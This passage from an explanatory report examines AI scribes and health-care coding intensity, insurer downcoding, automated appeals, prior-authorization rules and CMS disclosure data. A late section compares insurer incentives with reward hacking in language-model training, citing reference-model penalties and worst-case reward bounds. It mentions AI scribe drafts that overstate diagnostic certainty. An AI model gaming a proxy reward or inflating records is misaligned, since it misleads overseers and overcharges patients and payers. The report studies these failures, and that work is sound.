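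None of this shows that AI caused the increase, because the study did not identify which hospitals used AI. In TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity, reimbursement*, an executive at Blue Health Intelligence said the company inferred a link from sudden jumps at particular hospitals while AI tools were spreading. A hospital could produce a similar jump by retraining its human coders. Hospitals were also recording more severe illness long before generative AI. A study that Trilliant cites estimated that inpatient upcoding added $14.6 billion in payments in 2019.

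The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's national estimates should therefore carry little weight as measures of AI's effect. Its *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher* estimated that $2.3 billion in spending "may be tied to" more aggressive AI coding. HFMA (2026), an association of healthcare finance staff, reported that AI coding "drove" the increase. Nearly three-quarters of the $2.3 billion is outpatient spending, which the brief by Wennberg and colleagues did not examine.

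In September the association published another estimate, $942 million over two years for its own member companies, according to LaPointe (2026) in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*. About 70% of that amount came from secondary diagnoses, some of which software could find from a single laboratory value, according to Bot Mutiny's *BCBSA* (2026). Vendors told LaPointe that their tools correct years of incomplete records, and they blamed the billing system.

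### Fuller records or inflated ones

The American Hospital Association replied for hospitals in an August 2026 fact sheet, attributing higher coding to an older population, more chronic disease, changes in coding guidelines and the movement of simpler care elsewhere, which leaves hospitals with sicker patients. It also says that hospitals have a legal duty to code accurately and that people still check the software's work.

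These trends are real, but they explain the anemia figures poorly. Population aging cannot have caused an eightfold rise in anemia diagnoses among new mothers in two years, when the increase at other hospitals in the same market was less than a seventh as large. The association also cites a 5% rise between 2019 and 2024 in hospitals' case-mix index, which it calls a standard measure of how sick patients are. But the index is an average of payment weights that depend on the hospitals' own codes, so it would rise if patients became sicker or if hospitals coded the same patients more intensively.

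In private, the two sides disagree less about whether coding intensity is rising. Trang (2026) reports on a January meeting of insurers, health systems and investors held by the Peterson Health Technology Institute, a nonprofit that evaluates health technology. Its director, Caroline Pearson, said participants agreed that scribes were increasing coding intensity "one hundred percent". Their agreement does not establish whether the additional codes are accurate.

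Blind review of recordings could help settle the question. Suppose clinics bill 50% of visits at level 4 or above without a scribe and 60% with one. Reviewers would listen to recordings of a random sample of both kinds of visit, see the test results and assign a level, without knowing whether the doctor used a scribe or what the clinic billed. If they put 60% of both groups at level 4 or above, the notes written without a scribe were incomplete, but if they put 50% of both groups there, the scribes inflated the bills.

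Dai and colleagues propose random audits that compare recordings with signed notes, and Trilliant also favors using recordings to check claims. But GAO warns that some tools may not store recordings or transcripts. GAO also found few independent studies of accuracy, though one vendor reports that its coding software is more than 95% accurate.

A recording cannot confirm that a patient has a disease, so reviewers would also need laboratory results and evidence of treatment. For anemia after childbirth, they could look for iron prescriptions, repeated blood tests and longer hospital stays, as well as transfusions. If diagnoses tripled while none of these increased, inflated coding would be the more likely explanation.

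As in Medicare Advantage, even accurate codes can lead to overpayment. Insurers and Medicare set their prices when doctors left many details out of their notes, so the price for a "complex" visit may be based on sicker patients than those who now qualify. Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) warns that more intensive coding would raise costs "even if accurate".

### How certain the drafts sound

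In a clinic or doctor's office, coders may not code a diagnosis that the note calls "probable" or "suspected" and must code the symptom instead, according to HCC Buddy's *AI scribe drafts can read more certain than the visit was* (2026). For hospital inpatients, they may code an uncertain diagnosis as if it were established. An AI-drafted outpatient note that changes "possible heart failure" to "heart failure" could therefore add a diagnosis the doctor never made.

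*Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this problem at the University of California, Irvine. The study compared 62,811 sections of AI-drafted outpatient notes with the versions that clinicians signed, using a list of 536 terms such as "likely" and "definitely". In about 10% of sections, clinicians' rewording changed the use of these terms. Of those sections, 52% became less certain and 38% more certain. Clinicians added such terms to 4,803 sections whose original wording had none, and removed them entirely from 3,135.

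This suggests that clinicians sometimes find the drafts too definite, but the effect may be smaller than it looks. The reworded text contained 49% more of the listed terms but was also 43% longer on average, so the terms were hardly more frequent per word. The list contained 386 terms for uncertainty and only 46 for certainty, so almost any added detail was more likely to count as doubt. The most common change was from "likely" to "possibly", and neither word would justify coding the diagnosis in a clinic.

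The comparison also left out sentences that clinicians deleted or wrote from scratch, which far outnumbered those they reworded. Zhou and colleagues did not examine billing or count overconfident drafts that clinicians signed unchanged. Those drafts would matter most, because an error that a clinician corrects does not reach the bill.

### Automatic downcoding and automated appeals

Insurers have begun to respond to higher billing codes with automatic reductions. Dai and colleagues report that in October 2025, Cigna began lowering many level 4 and 5 visits by one level unless the records clearly supported the higher one. Aetna's Medicaid plan in Kentucky has a similar program. The American Hospital Association complains that such programs often cut payments without a review of the medical record, and that insurers often reverse the cuts on appeal.

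Suppose an insurer cuts its payments for 100 level 4 visits by $30 each, and 80 of those visits were coded correctly. It saves $3,000, but it owed $2,400 of that. If doctors successfully contest 20 of the correct ones, the insurer still keeps $1,800 it owed. Its software has the same weakness as a scribe that inflates notes, because it treats the code as a stand-in for the patient's condition and changes the payment without checking the patient. The cuts also give honest doctors a reason to buy a scribe, since a longer note is their best defense.

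Contesting a small payment cut by hand is hardly worthwhile. The Peterson Health Technology Institute cites an estimate that each round of a prior authorization request costs the provider $20 to $30 and the insurer $40 to $50. If a dispute over a downcoded visit cost about as much, the two sides would together spend around $70 to settle a $30 difference. Providers now have AI that writes appeals and justifications for treatment. If AI lowered each side's costs by 80%, a dispute would cost them $14 in total, but providers could then afford to contest every payment cut. If they filed five times as many disputes, the two sides would spend as much as before.

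Participants at the January meeting on which the Peterson Health Technology Institute based its report described "bot wars", in which automated exchanges multiplied the messages about each prior authorization request. One provider said the review queue kept growing because "bots don't get tired of asking questions". These accounts come from people in the industry, and nobody has measured how common such exchanges are. The institute found no evidence yet that AI had lowered the average cost per claim once the price of the software is included.

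Shared software may work better than competing programs. In a pilot at Cleveland Clinic, a tool from Optum Rx, UnitedHealth's pharmacy business, checked drug requests against the insurer's rules. Optum itself reported 88% fewer appeals and 68% fewer denials for missing information. The method is easiest to apply when the rules are clear, and it would not resolve a dispute about whether a patient's anemia was serious enough to code.

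### Who bears the cost

The insurer pays a higher bill first, unless the patient has not yet met her deductible. In that case she pays the entire additional $30 for the same visit. Employers and workers pay later through premiums. Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026) reports that the consulting firm PwC expects medical costs to rise by 9% in employer plans and 8.5% in individual plans in 2027. PwC names providers' use of AI documentation tools as one of the largest causes. The forecast covers all causes, so it does not show how much AI adds.

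In Medicare Advantage, a detailed note can raise both the doctor's fee and the government's risk-adjusted payment to the insurer. Insurers that object to hospitals' coding may therefore profit, at taxpayers' expense, from fuller notes about their own Medicare members. The American Hospital Association accuses these insurers of wanting "a sicker enrollee population" when the government pays them and a healthier one when hospitals bill them.

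Clinics without AI scribes may also lose money. If insurers respond to higher codes by cutting rates for everyone, a clinic that still bills most visits at level 3 receives less for the same work. Dai and colleagues expect small practices and clinics that serve poor patients to adopt the tools last, because of the cost or a fear of breaking billing rules. Those clinics could face the lower rates without having shared in the early gains.

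## Payment, audit and disclosure rules that make errors costly

An insurer that wrongly refuses to cover a nursing facility stay usually has to pay for it if the patient wins her appeal, and a clinic that bills for a more complex visit than it provided usually has to return the difference if an auditor notices. Neither ends up worse off than if it had made the right decision, and each keeps the money unless the error is successfully challenged.

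### When a wrong decision stops paying

Let g be what an operator gains from a wrong denial or an unsupported code, and d the probability that someone catches and reverses it. Let F be the penalty the operator then pays on top of giving up the gain. The operator keeps g with probability 1 − d and loses F with probability d, so the error stops paying when

F ≥ g × (1 − d) / d.

If an operator only has to return the money when an error is caught, its expected profit per error is g × (1 − d), where g is the gain and d is the chance of being caught. This is above zero unless every error is caught, so repayment alone is not enough. If one error in six is caught, the penalty on top of repayment must be at least five times the gain to offset the gains from the other five.

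HHS OIG's figures imply that insurers reverse about one in six of their skilled nursing denials. The penalty needed depends on d, the share of wrong denials that are reversed, which in turn depends on how many of the unappealed denials were wrong. If every denial was wrong, d is one in six, and the penalty would have to be $63,500 when a wrong denial saves the insurer $12,700, as in the earlier comparison with home visits. If 13% of the unappealed denials were wrong, d is about 62% and a penalty of $7,900 is enough. If 95% were, d is 18% and the penalty must be about $58,000. CMS therefore cannot set the right penalty without examining unappealed denials.

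The condition also assumes that the operator knows it is making an error. If an insurer thinks a denial has an even chance of being wrong, and one wrong denial in six is caught, it expects to be caught one time in twelve. The penalty must then be eleven times the gain. A penalty that high would lead insurers to approve some care that patients don't need.

The chance of detection, d, has been tiny for diagnosis codes. CMS's older audits sampled 201 members from about one contract in 20 each year, so a particular member of a 50,000-member contract had about a one in 5,000 chance of being sampled. Those audits alone would have deterred an unsupported code worth $3,400 only if the penalty had been about $17 million. Lawsuits add to the risk, but even repayment plus triple damages, which Massachusetts is seeking from UnitedHealthcare, deters false codes only if at least a quarter of them are caught.

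### Five ways to change the sum

Regulators can raise d, raise F or lower g. An operator could find a way around each of these rules.

| Rule | Intended effect | How an operator could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits of denials nobody appealed | Catches errors that patients did not contest | Refuse requests on grounds the audit leaves out, or discourage doctors from filing them |
| Flat fees for reviewers | Removes the reviewer's gain from a denial | Rush through cases, or hire only the contractors that deny most |
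| Payment for measured accuracy | Makes correct decisions profitable | Improve only the decisions that count toward the measure |
| Penalties scaled to the error rate | Charges for errors outside the audited sample | Add easy, correct denials to dilute the rate |
| Exemptions for providers with good records | Removes the opportunity to deny their requests | Refuse enough requests to keep profitable doctors from qualifying |

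Random audits can measure errors that nobody complained about, as HHS OIG's audit of 2019 denials did. HHS OIG also audited 100 of podiatrists' claims for office visits and found that 44 broke Medicare's rules. It estimated that $39.6 million of the $222.5 million Medicare had paid, or 18%, was improper, so a penalty based on the 44% of claims that broke the rules would have been far too high. HHS OIG recommended that CMS consider whether more oversight was needed, and CMS agreed. The audit is good evidence that a small sample can reveal a large problem, but it is not evidence that podiatrists billed more carefully afterward.

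An audit also has to make the operator fix past errors. According to the trade site RISE Health, CMS found that some insurers had corrected faulty eligibility data but had not revisited the drug claims they had rejected because of it. Some members were left without medicines they needed.

Extrapolating an audit's error rate to all the denials it sampled from can remove the need for a large penalty multiple. In the earlier example, 984 of 1,200 skilled nursing denials went unappealed. Suppose an auditor samples 200 of those and finds 26 wrong, or 13%, which implies about 128 wrong denials among the 984. Charging the insurer $12,700 for each of the 26 would cost it $330,000. Charging it for all 128 would cost $1.6 million, which is all it gained from them. CMS adopted extrapolation for diagnosis codes in 2023, but a federal court struck down the rule.

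The charge should depend on the number of wrong denials, because an insurer can lower the share of its denials that are wrong without helping any patients. If 20 of its 100 denials are wrong, it can halve its error rate by correctly refusing 100 duplicate requests, while the same 20 patients still go without care.

CMS's ambulance program, which reimbursed reviewers only for their costs, is evidence that reviewers can find waste without a share of the savings. But a flat fee for each case rewards speed, much as Cigna's scorecards did. In Medicare Advantage, insurers would also still gain as much from denials if reviewers were paid flat fees.

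Medicare Advantage star ratings already reward plans for measured accuracy, but CMS is about to end that reward. The ratings penalize a plan when the independent reviewer overturns its decision. A plan can avoid this penalty by conceding appeals, so the measure provides little information about the plan's first decisions or about patients who never appeal.

Reed Smith, a law firm, lists this measure among those CMS will drop from the 2029 ratings, which are based on what plans do in 2027. CMS is also dropping measures of how promptly plans decide appeals, how many complaints they receive and how many members leave. According to AHA (2026), CMS wanted to remove measures of administrative processes and measures that don't help beneficiaries tell plans apart. If all plans conceded appeals to protect their scores, their scores would look alike regardless of how good their first reviews were.

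The change may hurt patients who do appeal, because plans will have less reason to concede. If reversals become much less common in 2027, concern for the ratings was probably one reason insurers reversed so many denials. To avoid this weakness, a reward for accuracy would have to cover a random sample of all denials. It would also have to be large, and WISeR's quality multiplier changes a vendor's payment by at most 10%.

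WISeR also shows how hard it is to judge a doctor from a few cases. A doctor can earn an exemption if nine of ten requests are approved. If 80% of her requests typically meet Medicare's rules, she has a 38% chance of passing by luck. The exemption then lasts at least a year, during which the vendor may ask for no more than ten of her records, according to CMS. If a record does not support the treatment, the only consequences are that Medicare takes back the payment for that claim and she may eventually lose her exemption.

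### What the federal rule requires insurers to publish

CMS's main rule on prior authorization, CMS-0057-F, dates from 2024 and covers Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, the Children's Health Insurance Program and the individual plans sold on HealthCare.gov. Medicare Advantage and Medicaid plans must decide standard requests within seven days and urgent ones within 72 hours, but HealthCare.gov plans still have 15 days for standard requests. California Insider reports that insurers must also now give a specific reason for each denial. A doctor who knows the reason can tell whether to send a missing scan or contest the insurer's judgment, so the requirement should raise d unless insurers give stock answers.

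The rule also requires insurers to post yearly figures on their websites. The first set covered 2025 and was due by March 31, 2026. KFF collected the figures from 14 large insurers and weighted them by enrollment.

| | Medicare Advantage | Medicaid managed care | Federal Marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard requests denied | 12% | 14% | 18% |
| Urgent requests denied | 10% | 12% | 16% |
| Appealed standard denials reversed | 67% | 47% | 43% |
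| Median time to answer a standard request | 1 day | 1 day | 0.9 days |

Medicare Advantage insurers reversed the largest share of appealed denials. HHS OIG has suggested that this is because the other two programs lack Medicare Advantage's automatic independent review. But company policy evidently matters too, since UnitedHealth reversed 81% of appealed denials even in Medicaid, where the other insurers reversed between 22% and 48%.

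The median times suggest that the new seven-day limit makes no difference to most requests. It should help patients whose requests used to take longer, but the median gives no information about those requests. Insurers do not have to publish the share of requests they answered on time.

### How an average hides a change

An insurer's overall denial rate can barely change even when it denies far more requests for one type of care. Between 2019 and 2022, UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for all Medicare Advantage requests rose from 7.3% to 7.6%. Its rate for post-acute care, which accounts for some of the most expensive requests an insurer receives, rose from 8.7% to 22.7%, according to the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. If one request in 50 was for post-acute care, that increase would have added less than 0.3 percentage points to the overall rate.

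A reform that helps patients can raise an insurer's published denial rate. Suppose an insurer refuses 100 of 1,000 requests for approval. Doctors with good records file 500 of those requests, and the insurer refuses 10 of them. If it exempts those doctors, it will refuse 90 of the remaining 500 requests. Denials fall by a tenth, but the denial rate rises from 10% to 18%. An insurer could also lower its rate by requiring approval for cheap services that it never refuses.

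The rule requires insurers to report percentages but not the counts behind them. An insurer that reports reversing 0% of appealed denials may have rejected every appeal or received none. In an earlier analysis, KFF found that Medicare Advantage insurers that received more requests per member tended to deny a smaller share of them, so denials per member were similar across insurers with quite different denial rates.

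CMS has begun to fix some of these problems. In its July 2026 template, it tells insurers that it expects counts but does not require them. According to KFF, a broader rule that CMS proposed on April 10, 2026 would require insurers to report counts and the share of requests that remain denied after appeal, and would standardize how they calculate each rate. The rule would not require separate figures for each type of service, so it would not have exposed the change at UnitedHealthcare.

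In 2025 Massachusetts required insurers in its private market to submit prior authorization figures for each category of service. It later banned prior authorization for many kinds of in-network care, including some services, such as physical therapy, that its analysis had found insurers reviewed often and usually approved. The state could not have identified those services from a single denial rate. Most workers with insurance through their jobs are in plans that private employers fund themselves, and those plans publish no prior authorization data.

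### Data on individual requests

In 2024, the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations asked CMS to collect figures for each type of service and to audit insurers whose denial rates rose sharply. In 2026, HHS OIG recommended that CMS collect records of individual requests. In its reply to public comments on a proposed data collection, CMS acknowledged that it had no denial data for particular services and did not know which services required prior authorization.

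The White House budget office approved that data collection in September 2025 as compulsory for all Medicare Advantage plans. In December, CMS decided to begin with a voluntary pilot, according to LeadingAge. Mulcahy (2025), in *Service Level Data Collection for Initial Determinations and Appeals*, told insurers that CMS expected the first data in late 2026 and hoped to include all plans in 2027. KFF does not expect the data to be available for several years.

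For every request, a plan will report the service, the diagnosis, the dates, the decision, the main reason for any denial, and whether it applied its own coverage criteria. Appeal records will carry the original case number, so CMS will be able to see which kinds of denial go unappealed. Each record will also identify the patient, so CMS could check whether people refused nursing care later returned to hospital. This would be one way to measure harm among patients who never appealed.

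The draft requires plans to say whether an outside contractor took part in a decision but not which one, so CMS could not separate naviHealth's denials from those of other contractors. It also has no specific code for denials due to missing documents. Plans could record these either as procedural or as a lack of medical necessity, so the data may not settle AHIP's objection about them.

Commenters asked CMS to record whether a plan had used AI in each decision, and CMS said it would consider this for future updates. A bill in Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, would require plans to report what share of certain requests they approved or denied with the help of AI. CMS has said only that it will "consider ways to publicize" the data from its own collection.

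### Remedies from machine learning

Wang and colleagues explain that developers who train a language model on human ratings usually subtract points as its answers drift away from those of a reference model. This limits how far the model can go in exploiting its reward. The Senate subcommittee's proposal to audit sharp rises in denial rates would similarly use an insurer's past practice as the reference. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 16.3% in 2021, so auditors could have stepped in before it reached 22.7%. But these audits would miss an insurer that has always denied too much care.

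Developers can also assume the worst about what a proxy leaves out. Liu and colleagues, building on the definition of reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues, train a system to do as well as possible under the least favorable true reward that fits the known correlation. They prove that, compared with the reference policy, a new policy changes the average true reward by at least

V × [r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(D − P²)].

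Here r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy, and V is the standard deviation of the true reward. P is how far the new policy raises the average proxy score, in standard deviations, and D measures how much its decisions differ from the reference policy's.

In the earlier example of 100 nursing requests, careful reviewers refused ten stays and aggressive reviewers refused 30. With careful review as the reference, r is 0.43, V is 0.42, P is 0.67 and D is 2.06. The formula gives −0.36 per request, or a possible loss of 36 points over the 100 requests, which matches the actual drop from 6 to −30. A system trained this way would have rejected aggressive review, even though it tripled the spending avoided. In tests on five simulated tasks, the method did better in the worst case than the earlier approach, which only penalized drift.

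The guarantee covers only decisions that the reference policy sometimes made. If careful reviewers never refused coverage to patients on ventilators, their records cannot show how much harm such refusals would do.

CMS could apply this pessimism by presuming that unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones unless the insurer proved otherwise. It would presume that 935 of the 984 unappealed denials were wrong and charge the insurer $11.9 million. If an independent audit found that only 13% were wrong, the charge would fall to $1.6 million, so the insurer would have a strong reason to pay for an audit. The presumption would be harsh, because appealed cases are probably stronger than the rest, and insurers would very likely challenge it in court.

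A third remedy is to keep one measure out of training and use it only as a check. Sahoo and Shenk could see their legal model's failure because they tested it for accuracy but did not reward it for accuracy. Wang and colleagues warn that a model and its evaluator can adapt to each other until they share blind spots, so the check has to remain independent. For insurers, the check could be an unannounced audit or patients' later health. Doctors need to know CMS's coverage criteria, but CMS can keep secret which denials it will examine. If it later turned the results into a star rating, insurers would work to improve the rating, and CMS would need another check.

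These remedies work for developers because they want the true reward to rise. A company whose chatbot pads its answers has good reason to retrain it, and Optum likewise worked with Obermeyer and colleagues to improve its cost model. But an insurer that profits from wrong denials may regard savings as the true reward. It could use the same pessimistic training to avoid denials that might lead to expensive appeals, while still refusing patients who are unlikely to appeal.

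The remedies are therefore more useful to whoever pays the operator and bears the cost of its errors. An employer that funds its own health plan could demand random audits from the insurer that runs it, although the employer also saves money when the insurer refuses care. CMS has less of a conflict in Medicare Advantage, where the plan keeps the immediate savings from a denial. In WISeR, Medicare keeps most of the savings, so CMS has a financial reason not to search thoroughly for wrong denials.
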